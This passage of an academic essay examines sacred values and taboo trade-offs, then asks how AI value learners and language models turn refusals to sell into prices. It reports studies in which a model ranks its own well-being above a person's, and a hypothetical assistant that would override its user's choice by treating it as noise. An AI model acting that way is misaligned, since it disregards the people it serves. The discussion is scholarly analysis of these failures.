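An experiment with real money should help with this problem. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) recruited 43 adults for *The price of your soul*, 32 of whom did most of the tasks in a brain scanner. Participants read statements ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being", then made 62 choices between a statement and its opposite. Afterwards they learned, to their surprise, that they could sell their answers. Someone who had chosen "You believe in God" could take money to sign a document stating the opposite.

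For each answer, a participant could name a price from $1 to $100 or keep the answer out of the sale. She then rolled dice to get a number up to 100. If the number was higher than her price, she sold the answer for that many dollars. Someone who asked for $30 and rolled 70 would get $70, so she had no reason to ask for more than her true minimum. On average, participants put a price on 58.6 per cent of their answers, but the share ranged from 8.1 to 100 per cent. Most either asked for $1 or refused to sell. Berns and colleagues count the answers that people kept out of the sale as sacred.

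The experiment classifies two people in the same way if both refuse at these prices, even though one might refuse to sign away her belief in God for any sum and the other might do it for $5,000. The real stakes were also much lower than $100. Participants received the average over all their answers, sold and unsold, so offering one more answer for sale at $1 raised the expected payment by only about 80 cents. Even a perfect roll would have added only $1.61. Many people would refuse to deny their religion in writing for 80 cents even if they didn't regard it as beyond price.

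Berns and colleagues reply that requests became rarer as the price approached $100, which suggests to them that a higher limit would have made little difference. This would be convincing if everyone's prices followed one smooth pattern. But we can learn little from people who asked for $40 to call themselves cat people about those who refused to deny God. The second group may have had prices in the thousands, or no price at all.

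Participants also sold less than the value itself, because nobody had to act on what they signed. A believer who signed the paper could still go to church the next morning. Participants put their answers up for sale more often than they had said they would accept money in a hypothetical trade, but the hypothetical trade required much more, such as disavowing a belief in God for the rest of one's life.

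Six to fourteen months later, 28 of the 32 people who had been in the scanner were given the same choices again online. Their sacred answers were 96.4 per cent consistent, and more stable than their other answers. This shows that their convictions lasted, but not that they would still have refused money, because nobody offered them any the second time. When asked how they had chosen, they gave right and wrong as the reason for 73.2 per cent of their sacred answers and 27.8 per cent of the rest.

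The scans came from the first stage, before participants knew about the sale. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier studies had linked to moral judgement, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which they had linked to retrieving rules. Statements they later put up for sale produced more activity in parts of the parietal lobes associated with costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues conclude that people handle sacred values as rules about right and wrong, without calculating their utility.

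This inference identifies a kind of thinking from activity in a brain region, but most regions have several functions. In *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of related research, Niazi (2026) rates the direct brain evidence on sacred values as moderate and warns against inferences of this kind. Even if people retrieve a rule, such as "never sell a friend", a scan would not show what justifies it, just as a scan of someone recalling that seven eights are fifty-six would not show why that is true.

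Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned 30 men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant group that carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The researchers counted a value as sacred only if the man refused any material incentive to give it up and resisted social pressure. When the men rated their willingness to fight and die, they had less activity in brain regions associated with weighing costs if the value was sacred than if it was not. Defining sacred values this way avoids the $100 ceiling but relies on what the men said they would refuse. The study had no comparison group of ordinary people because its purpose was to understand radicalised ones.

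### Money that makes a deal worse

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Every deal required the participants' side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land in the West Bank or the refugees' right of return. Some versions added money or other material benefits, and in others the opposing side also gave up something it held sacred.

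Among people who held the issue sacred, adding material benefits to the deal increased violent opposition to it. A painful symbolic concession by the other side reduced that opposition, although the concession brought them no land or income.

Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a similar finding from a study of attitudes to Iran's nuclear programme. Some participants read about a deal in which the United States would reduce its aid to Israel and pay Iran $40 billion. Those who regarded the programme as sacred expressed less support and more anger when the deal included money. The questions asked them to predict how the Iranian people would react, so their answers may partly reflect their views of other Iranians.

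These results go beyond a plain refusal, because adding money made the deal worse. Neither ranking land above money nor treating the two as incomparable explains that. If land is better than any sum of money, giving it up for peace and $1 billion is still better than giving it up for peace alone. The same is true if land and money are incomparable, so long as the extra money is worth having. To explain the anger, we have to suppose that the money changes what the deal means, perhaps from a sacrifice for peace into a sale. The studies therefore support Raz's claim about the symbolism of cash, but not his further claim that the symbolism depends on a belief in incomparability.

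The studies are limited because participants were reacting to imaginary deals, often ones that would affect a whole nation, and faced no consequences for expressing anger. A family that actually had to leave a settlement might be angry about the compensation and take it anyway, especially if it had small children and nowhere to live.

### Paid blood

The other empirical question is whether payment changes how people act. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss gave the classic answer in *The Gift Relationship* (1970), which compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many people sold their blood. He argued that a market in blood discourages people from giving and weakens their sense of community. He also argued that it produces worse blood, because someone who needs the money has a reason to conceal an illness. This mattered because hepatitis was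 a serious danger at the time and hospitals had no good way to screen for it.

His comparison could not show that payment caused the difference, because the two countries differed in many other ways. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson reported a more direct test in Sweden. They asked 262 people who had never given blood whether they would take the health examination needed to become donors. One group was offered no payment, a second was offered 50 kronor (about $7), and a third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to charity.

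Among women, 52 per cent agreed without payment, 30 per cent agreed for 50 kronor, and 53 per cent agreed when they could give the money to charity. Men's willingness did not differ significantly between the groups. The women who could give the money away could also have kept it, so they had every option that the women who were simply paid had. Perhaps being able to give it to charity let them show themselves, or others, that they were not doing it for the money.

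The effect does not seem to hold for rewards in general. Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer studied more than 10,000 people who had already given blood to the Swiss Red Cross, and offered some of them lottery tickets. The tickets raised the donation rate by about 5 percentage points, from 42 per cent. In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran their own experiment. Drives that offered gifts attracted more donors, and more valuable gifts had a larger effect, without increasing the proportion of people who were ineligible to give. However, a substantial part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive that offered nothing.

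Two reviews from 2013 reached different conclusions. Claudia Niza, Burcu Tung and Theresa Marteau pooled trials of incentives and found that the odds of donating blood were 1.22 times as high with an incentive. The margin of error ran from 0.91 to 1.63, so the true effect could have been a useful increase or a slight fall. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that 18 of 19 incentives studied in the field increased donations. The reviews counted different studies, and many rewards in the second were gifts such as T-shirts or gift cards, which may not carry the same meaning as cash.

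On this evidence, Titmuss was probably wrong that any reward reduces the supply of blood, though a small cash payment may put off some first-time donors. His worry about motives is harder to test. Suppose a town's blood drive offers a $10 gift card, and 30 new donors come for the card while the 100 regular donors come as before. The Red Cross would record a 30 per cent increase even if the regulars now felt less generous, as Titmuss feared. A follow-up after the offer ended would help a little, because regulars whose motives had changed might stop coming. In a later Red Cross experiment with gift cards worth $5 to $15, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found no long-term effect on donations, which suggests that the regulars kept their original motives.

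Such evidence matters to the corruption argument because healthy blood or a healthy kidney works just as well if someone has paid for it, so the argument depends on what payment does to donors.

### Late parents and nuclear waste

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports the best-known experiment on prices and motives. It studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Late collections at those centres rose over the next few weeks to roughly twice their earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, lateness stayed high. Lateness changed little at the four centres that had no fine.

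Many writers conclude that the fine turned an imposition on the teacher into a service that parents could buy. A mother who once rushed out of a meeting so the teacher wouldn't have to wait could now stay another twenty minutes and pay $3. Critics of markets fear a similar change, in which a price alters how people value something. The persistence of the effect suggests that such a change can be hard to reverse.

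Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents may not have known how the centre would respond to repeated lateness, and some may have feared that it would exclude their child. On this account, parents learned from the $3 fine that the worst consequence was mild, and they remembered this after the fine ended. Their feelings about the teacher never changed. The experiment cannot settle which explanation is right, because it recorded when parents arrived and not what they thought. It also involved only ten centres in one city. A fine of $100 would presumably have brought most parents back on time.

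The size of a payment mattered in another of their experiments, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), in which Israeli school pupils collected money for charity. Unpaid pupils raised an average of about 239 shekels. Pupils offered an amount equal to 1 per cent of what they collected raised 154, and those offered 10 per cent raised 219. Even a small payment seems to have made some of them think of collecting as a badly paid job.

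In Switzerland, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a similar effect where much more was at stake. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports their survey of about 300 people in a region the government was considering for a nuclear waste site. Just over half said they would accept the site in their community. When the researchers added that residents would receive yearly compensation, acceptance fell to about a quarter, and raising the offer made almost no difference.

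Residents may have thought of accepting the site as a civic duty until the offer of money made it seem like taking a bribe. Or the offer may have made them think the site was more dangerous than they had supposed. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about risk and found little evidence for the second explanation, which makes the first more likely. But a resident who refuses a bribe to accept nuclear waste need not believe that safety is incomparable with money, and she may still buy a cheaper car with fewer airbags.

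### Asking the public about kidneys

Kidney sales are illegal almost everywhere, so researchers mostly have to ask people about them. For *Sacred Values?*, the economists Julio Elías, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis surveyed 3,417 Americans to test whether information on how payment might relieve the organ shortage would change their views. Support for payment was 52 per cent among people who had not read the information and 71 per cent among those who had. Many people who would otherwise have opposed payment were evidently willing to consider its consequences. But the information presented the case for payment, and a text about the harm done to sellers might have reduced support.

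In a later VoxEU column, *Understanding moral repugnance*, the same economists ask whether opposition to payment is a sacred value, meaning a position that people will not trade for other considerations. They suggest that if it is, the ban and its costs would be justified. This moves too quickly from an attitude to a policy. A government may have good reasons to respect a conviction that most citizens hold, but the strength of that conviction does not show whether it is true.

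To find out how firm the opposition was, the economists asked Americans to judge different ways of paying donors, and varied how many extra transplants each would produce. Many people supported or opposed payment regardless of the number, but roughly a fifth would switch to supporting it if it produced enough transplants. These people were weighing lives against whatever they disliked about payment. The consistent opponents may have held a value that they would not trade, or they may have wanted a larger benefit than the survey could offer, much as the people who kept their answers in the Berns auction may have wanted more than $100.

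Respondents particularly disliked schemes in which the patient would pay the donor directly, which many thought unfair. They were more willing to let a public agency pay. If they had objected mainly to putting a price on part of the body, the source of the payment should not have mattered much.

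## What a value learner infers when someone refuses a price

The economists who surveyed Americans about paying for kidneys could not tell whether the firmest opponents would reject payment whatever the benefit or accept it if the benefit were larger. A value learner, an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, faces the same difficulty. Most value learners record what they infer as a numerical score, so when someone refuses to trade a friendship for money, the system usually has to turn her refusal into a number.

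### From choices to scores

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare two answers to the same request, such as a blunt and a sympathetic reply to someone panicking about a presentation, and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, then learns to give each answer a single score. The method assumes that the chance of someone choosing answer A over answer B is

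1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The chance that a person chooses A is the logistic function of A's lead in score. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by one point, and 95 per cent when A leads by three. Training adjusts the scores until the choices people made are as probable as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

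This is only one step in current practice. Chatbots also learn from example answers, and from tasks such as mathematics problems where a computer can check the result. Lambert says training on preferences mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to define. Developers also train models on written principles, and a principle such as "do not encourage users to sell their friends" contains no price. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "values-as-text" and gives Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec as examples.

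But when principles conflict, something has to determine which one takes priority. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, remarks that "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, says that developers trade off such principles during training, with reward models that still use a single scale. Written principles therefore reduce the role of scores but don't eliminate it.

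Researchers use much the same formula to infer people's goals from their behaviour. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the usual version, which has a setting for how reliably a person picks the better option, from random choice to no errors. They object that giving every option a number assumes complete preferences, meaning that the person prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Such numbers cannot record that neither option is better and that the two are also not equal.

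A system could, however, put friendship and money on one scale without implying that anyone should ever sell a friend. On the bounded scale invented earlier for friendship and market goods, a friendship has a finite score that no sum of money can reach.

### One friendship and two offers

Suppose a billionaire offers Hana $1,000,000 to end her friendship with Lucy, and Hana refuses. A year later, she takes a $20,000 bonus to move to a distant city, knowing the friendship will not survive.

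A simple value learner might assume that the friendship has a price, F, and that Hana tends to accept offers above F and refuse offers below it. The chance that she accepts an offer of p dollars is then the logistic function of (p − F)/s, where s measures the noise in her choices. If s is $100,000, she has a 73 per cent chance of accepting an offer $100,000 above F and a 27 per cent chance of accepting one $100,000 below it.

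F would have to be below $20,000 to explain the move and above $1,000,000 to explain her refusal. With s fixed at $100,000, the best fit is F = $510,000, halfway between them. Each offer is then $490,000 on the wrong side of her supposed price, so the model gives each of her actual choices only about a 0.7 per cent chance. It also gives her a 95 per cent chance of selling the friendship for $800,000, which nobody who knew her would believe.

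The fit improves if the learner can also adjust s. At s = $1,000,000, the model gives each of Hana's choices a 38 per cent chance. Both chances approach 50 per cent as s increases, so the learner keeps raising s without limit. The model then treats her choices as coin tosses, and any price for the friendship fits them equally well.

More evidence would show that this is wrong. If ten people each took a job like Hana's and refused an offer like the billionaire's, the chance of coin tosses producing all twenty choices would be about one in a million. But a learner that can adjust only F and s could still do no better than coin tosses.

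Suppose the learner has data on Hana's refusal but not on the move. A higher F always makes the refusal more probable, so no finite value of F fits best. To report a price, the learner needs a prior, an assumption about which prices are likely before it sees any choices. Suppose s is again $100,000 and the prior makes higher prices steadily less likely. If prices average $500,000 under the prior, the estimate after Hana's refusal is about $1.4 million. If they average $5 million, it is about $6 million. The difference between these estimates comes entirely from the prior, though either could be mistaken for a discovery about Hana.

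### A separate cost for selling

The model fits badly because it treats the two offers as the same trade at different prices. People react very differently to a direct exchange, like the billionaire's offer, and to an indirect one, like the job. The obvious fix is to add a cost, K, for the act of taking cash to end a friendship. Hana then takes the job if the bonus exceeds F, but accepts the billionaire's offer only if it exceeds F + K.

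This easily repairs the fit. With F = $5,000, K = $1,100,000 and s = $5,000, the model predicts a 95 per cent chance that she takes the job and that she will almost certainly refuse the million. The model is a numerical version of the three-place ranking Raz discusses, in which avoiding a naked exchange comes first.

The learner still prices the friendship, and the price is now lower than ever because the learner has moved most of the value from having Lucy as a friend to not selling her. The new price is also unreliable, since the job presumably brought Hana more than a bonus. If she also valued the work itself at $200,000, her choice would be consistent with any price for the friendship up to $220,000. Every increase in K makes the refusal more probable, so the size of K comes from the prior, as the size of F did when the learner saw only the refusal.

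A reward model of the kind Lambert describes would not need K. It scores a whole piece of text, so it could give "she sells a friend for a million dollars" a much lower score than "she moves away for a job". The bad fit came from assuming that only the amount of money mattered, not from using numbers, so it isn't evidence that friendship and money are incomparable. A system with good enough descriptions might predict everything Hana does.

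### Three ways to get a friendship wrong

Accurate predictions would not settle whether the system had represented her friendship properly. It could go wrong in any of three ways:

- **Wrong predictions.** The system expects choices that people do not make, such as Hana's selling the friendship for $800,000.
- **A wrong value relation.** The system predicts her choices correctly, but its scores imply that one good is better than another, or equally good, when neither is true.
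- **A wrong attitude.** The system's advice or actions treat a friend in a way that is unfit for friends. An assistant might correctly expect Hana to refuse the million and still suggest asking for two.

A system can have a wrong attitude in this sense without having feelings. Anderson and Pildes hold that people can express disrespect without intending any, and advice to haggle over Lucy would be disrespectful no matter what produced it.

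A score leaves out people's reasons. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she does not want flu. A learner that sees only her choice may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. The two men who lunch with the same colleague, one for her influence over promotions and one for her company, could get the same scores. If the colleague lost her job, an assistant that relied on those scores would give both men the same advice about whether to keep seeing her.

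De Font-Reaulx proposes a network that records how one valued outcome contributes to others. The value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about. The colleague's company would therefore have intrinsic value for one man and perhaps none for the other. These numbers can be used to distinguish a friend from a useful contact, but they are less useful for distinguishing love from admiration, since two goods might have the same intrinsic value and still call for different treatment.

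Who is right about friendship determines which of the three errors a single score must involve. Raz allows that a ranking might fit people's choices, so on his view the score could predict them perfectly. The error would be in the value relation, because the score would rank two goods that Hana, as a friend, must regard as incomparable. But in 1986 Raz also held that people outside friendship make no mistake if they compare it with money. A machine that has no friends could then make its own ranking of the two without error, and would be wrong only if it presented that ranking as Hana's.

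For Anderson, the main danger is the wrong attitude. Scoring a friend treats her as something with a weight, when what matters is what Hana owes her. Scoring her also means asserting a comparison that Anderson thinks is neither true nor false unless someone has a good reason to make it. A developer might reply that there is a good reason, because the system needs the comparison in order to choose. Anderson could fairly answer that this is a reason to build a different system. Similarly, if a taxi firm's software could dispatch cars only by ranking passengers by their worth as people, the firm would have a reason to replace the software rather than rank the passengers.

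Chang's view of friendship is the easiest to fit on one scale. If a close friendship is better than any amount of market goods, a single score can represent that, provided that the value of money levels off. She would find a single score much less suitable for two careers on a par, since it has to rank one higher or make them equal. If they are equal, a slightly higher salary makes one career better, which seems wrong in the case of the lawyer and the clarinettist. A system could also rank friendship and money correctly and still have the wrong attitude, because nothing in Chang's argument makes it acceptable to haggle over Eve.

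### An answer for people who will not compare

The simplest remedy is to let people decline to choose. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a perfectly rational person who isn't allowed to decline. She judges options on two scales and must choose between options that are each better on one scale. She combines the scales with a weight that varies a little each time, so she sometimes reverses her choice. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a learner will then model her as someone who makes random errors.

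This matters for what the system does as well as what it records. In their model, an assistant can act at once, do nothing, or let the person decide. If the assistant is certain what she wants and thinks she makes errors, letting her decide is never its best option. Suppose an assistant with authority over Hana's affairs is certain that her friendship is worth $510,000. It will count the billionaire's million as a gain of $490,000, and any chance that she refuses as a chance of losing that gain:

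| Noise in Hana's choices (s) | Chance that she refuses the million | Expected loss from letting her decide |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.7% | $3,600 |
| $500,000 | 27% | $134,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 38% | $186,000 |
| $10,000,000 | 49% | $239,000 |

The assistant expects to lose more by consulting her as her choices look more like noise. If it were properly uncertain about her price, it might do better to ask her. Benavoli and colleagues argue that assistants need this uncertainty.

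They also propose letting people answer that neither option is better. A learner can then fit two or more scales instead of one, and treat an option as better only if it scores higher on all of them. In one of their examples, a learner given 100 such choices among 60 options recovered both of a simulated person's scales, as far as choices can reveal them.

If Hana could answer "I will not compare", the learner would not have to find a price between $20,000 and $1,000,000. But she could mean that neither the friendship nor the money is better, that the friendship is far better, that Lucy is not for sale, or that the question is insulting. Wang doubts that such an answer would work on a large scale, because most people cannot reliably distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. A small group of experts would answer more precisely, but they would not represent everyone else.

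Misreading her answer could also be dangerous. Sen's rule permits either of two incomparable options, so a system that recorded Hana's refusal as incomparability and followed his rule could accept the million for her. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues use, the assistant would do nothing, which is safer. Her choices do not look like those of their wavering person anyway, since she would presumably refuse the billionaire every time. It would help to ask whether she would mind if someone else picked for her. Hana would be appalled, whereas someone who cannot rank two holidays may be happy with a coin toss.

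Wang suggests a way to detect incomparability without asking people to report it. A system could contain several reward models that weigh the same goods slightly differently, and count an option as better only when all of them rank it higher. Suppose three models price Hana's friendship at $600,000, $1.5 million and $4 million. All three rank it above a dollar, so the system avoids the absurd result that Chang finds in Raz's view. Their rankings differ at $1,000,000, and still differ if the billionaire adds $10,000, as one would expect of incomparable options. But at $5 million, all three rank the money higher. The system therefore represents Hana as unsure about one offer and willing to sell for a much larger one, which is not how she sees her friendship.

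### Rules about what the system may do

Developers could instead forbid some actions outright. A rule that the assistant must never take or recommend cash for ending a friendship would prevent the worst results of the fitted price. Developers could also adopt it without deciding between Raz, Anderson and Chang, because it implies nothing about how the friendship and the money compare. A learner could not infer such a rule from Hana's refusals alone, because any finite number of refusals also fits a very high price.

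Benavoli and colleagues recommend giving strict priority to one instruction, an order to shut down. Their system compares its options first by whether they comply with that order, and considers how well they perform its task only to break ties. They acknowledge that such priorities work less well when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that gave absolute priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive out for coffee, since every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

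The rule for Hana's assistant therefore has to forbid selling the friendship. If it forbade any loss of the friendship, the assistant would advise her against taking any job in another city. A rule against selling is also much clearer, and it doesn't interfere with ordinary life.

But the rule also forbids a sale that would pay for a dying mother's operation. The developers could add exceptions for needs that serious, but they would have to decide where the exceptions stop, which requires the same comparison a friend faces when asking which reasons friendship excludes. That may be acceptable, since people can argue about a written exception more easily than about a number inside a reward model. The rule also doesn't help with the job offer, where Hana might want advice.

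### Asking what a person pays attention to

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which represent the structure of people's values and the reasons behind them as well as their choices. They argue that a preference for a career over relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Preferences also leave out social meaning. People applaud because applause is how an audience shows appreciation, and a model that only adds a private reward for clapping misses this meaning. Similarly, Hana refuses the billionaire's offer largely because of what taking the money would mean.

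Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed Moral Graph Elicitation, one example of a thick model. A language model interviews people about a difficult decision, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone who begins by quoting the Bible may, on reflection, care whether the girl can talk to a mentor with more life experience. The method keeps criteria that people regard as part of living well and discards those that are only a means to something else.

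In such an interview, Hana might say that when the billionaire called, she thought about whether she was treating Lucy as someone with a price. When she considered the job, she thought about the work, her savings and how often she could visit. These answers explain both choices without putting a price on the friendship. A system could also use them to predict that she would refuse if a newspaper offered her $50,000 for Lucy's secrets, even though none of her earlier choices involved secrets.

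This comes closest to what Anderson wants, because she holds that each way of valuing something involves its own pattern of attention. The method still compares values in its second stage, when people judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value or another in a particular situation, and a computer combines their judgements into a graph. Hana might judge it wiser to follow loyalty when someone offers cash, and wiser to follow care for her family when her mother needs an operation. She would be ranking considerations for one occasion, much as Anderson allows people to rank what they owe to a mother and a friend. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that both the process and its result were fair.

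People can agree that a process is fair even if it describes their values incorrectly. They may not know what moved them, and an interviewer can put ideas into their heads. Edelman and colleagues take the danger of manipulation seriously, and list as an open question how to tell real moral help from subtle influence. They also describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. For now, the approach describes Hana's friendship better than a price does, but there is little evidence about how well a machine could use it.

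### Machines that stop and ask

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes technology that would help people decide what career to pursue or whether to marry. But she thinks machines should recognise hard choices, by which she means choices between options on a par, and leave them to people. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she argues that forcing a ranking on such options distorts their value, and that systems acting on the distortion at scale become misaligned. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a publicly funded project in which she is developing this idea for AI systems.

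Wang objects that Chang does not say which kind of AI she means. A language model can already explain why a choice is hard, although Wang doubts that giving such an explanation amounts to facing a hard choice. Ordinary software has also made choices for people for decades without recognising that any were hard. Stopping to ask may also defeat a machine's purpose. A self-driving car that handed control to its passenger whenever safety and comfort conflicted would be useless and sometimes dangerous. Spizzirri similarly argues that such systems make too many decisions for people to review each one.

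People could answer some of these questions in advance. Wang describes a study of donated livers in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing organs between regions. They identified the rules that were worse than some alternative on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Nobody has to deliberate when a liver arrives, because people have already chosen the rule. Hana could likewise tell her assistant once how to treat offers for her friends. Deciding in advance answers the objection about speed for recurring choices, but not for unforeseen ones.

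The proposal works well for Hana's job offer. The work and the friendship might really be on a par for her, and an assistant that scored them and accepted the job would have taken over a decision that should be hers. It works badly for the billionaire's offer because, on Chang's own view, a close friendship is better than a million dollars' worth of market goods, so the choice isn't hard and the assistant should simply decline. If it stopped to ask whether Hana would like to give up Lucy for the money, she might be as offended as people were by the hospital manager who thought for a long time before saving a child. Wang says we would distrust someone who had no difficulty choosing between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother, but we would also distrust a friend who found the billionaire's offer difficult. A machine that asks only about hard choices therefore needs to know beforehand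 which choices are hard.

Chang thinks people settle hard choices by committing themselves to one of the options. If Hana commits to the new job, she may come to prefer it, though she did not prefer it before. Wang points out that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether she committed to the job, preferred it all along, or picked it arbitrarily. A value learner that treats her choice as evidence of an earlier preference would misdescribe her and could mislead others. Someone with the same job offer and an equally close friend might have committed to staying, but a learner trained on Hana's choice would advise her to go.

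## Exchange rates measured in language models

Researchers also infer language models' values by asking them to choose between outcomes. They use the choices to fit a score to each outcome, then calculate how much of one good scores the same as a given amount of another. In the best-known result, from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, one life in Japan scored about the same as ten lives in the United States. If these exchange rates described the models accurately, the models would have prices for goods that Raz and Anderson think nobody can compare with money.

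### From forced choices to a rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak or $500,000 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer, and the model had to answer with only the letter A or B. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, because some models favour one letter.

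They then gave each outcome a utility that varies a little from one question to the next, with an average μ and a spread σ. The chance that the model chooses outcome X over outcome Y is

Φ((μX − μY) / √(σX² + σY²)),

where Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns X's lead into a probability. The chance is 50 per cent when the averages are equal, and 84 per cent when X's lead equals the combined spread in the denominator. The researchers fitted the averages and spreads to the model's choices much as developers fit a reward model.

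To get a rate, the researchers varied the quantity of each good, such as the number of lives in a country, and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, on which each additional life adds less utility than the one before. The exchange rate is the ratio of the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, but b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life. If a differs between the two countries, the rate depends on how many lives are involved.

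By this method, GPT-4o's choices also implied a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life, and ranked the model's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that asking the model directly whether it favours any country may produce a denial. The choices were fairly orderly. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, with X chosen over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. GPT-4o's utilities also changed little when the researchers translated the questions or added typing errors.

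### A curve that always gives a price

The logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so if more of a good is always better, enough of it will match any fixed amount of anything else. Suppose a model chooses a close friendship over every sum up to $1 million, and the fit gives the friendship a utility of 5 and m dollars a utility of 0.5 ln m − 4. A million dollars has a utility of about 2.9, but the curve reaches 5 at about $66 million. A researcher could report this as the price of the friendship, even though the model never chose money over it.

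On the bounded scale invented earlier for friendship and market goods, no sum would be enough. Choices about sums up to $1 million could fit either the bounded curve or a logarithmic one, so the price would depend on which curve the researcher chose. Mazeika and colleagues check how well the logarithmic curve fits and leave out any good that it fits badly. This is statistically sensible, but a good whose value levelled off might then be left out instead of being reported as one that money cannot match.

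The problem is less serious for rates between lives in different countries, because the researchers compare quantities of similar things. Those rates instead raise Kenneth Walden's worry about comparing persons.

### News articles, school essays and hotel rooms

Such questions usually come up while a model is doing a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models chose among the same outcomes with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Fifty of the outcomes concerned matters such as lives, money, animals and the model's own future.

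The broad order of these outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. The exchange rates changed much more. The highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest for the median pair of outcomes, and 1.89 times for money and human life. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other settings.

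Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double between settings. But their rate is the ratio of two fitted utilities, and utility need not rise in proportion to money. If utility is logarithmic in money and zero at $1, doubling the utility means squaring the sum, so a good equivalent to $1,000 in one setting would be equivalent to $1 million in another. The dollar equivalents may therefore vary even more than the ratios do.

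People's answers also depend on the setting, sometimes for good reason, as when they treat direct and indirect exchanges of a friendship differently. A good reason to value a life less in a school essay than in a news article is harder to find.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for dollar amounts directly. They described a user's tastes and asked two kinds of questions about flights, flats and hotel rooms. In one, the models gave the most the user would pay for an item. In the other, they gave how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between two offers.

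The answers to the two kinds of question should agree. If the user would pay up to $300 for one room and $250 for another, and both cost $200, the second would have to become $50 cheaper to be as good a deal. Each model answered 300 such questions 15 times, and no model's full set of answers fitted a single set of dollar values. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and flats, and between 18.9 and 44.9 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

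People also price things inconsistently, and Ford and colleagues did not test any for comparison. The models estimated what somebody else would pay, so the results do not directly concern their own choices. But if a model cannot price a hotel room consistently, its precise price for a life deserves little trust. The study also excludes cases in which no finite sum would compensate the user, so it would leave out anyone who refuses to sell a friend at any price.

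### Whether the choices form a ranking

A ranking of values is necessary but not sufficient for an exchange rate between them. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, making 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

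A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets when the model had to favour the higher-ranked option at least half the time. When the researchers required a probability of at least 90 per cent for every pair, only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Swapping which wrong came first changed the result in 26 of 30 cases.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choices over severity and order, as many studies do. Four of the five models now seemed to have a coherent ranking, but the averaged rankings did not match those from the individual sets. An invented example shows how averaging can do this:

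| Choice | First order | Reversed order | Average |
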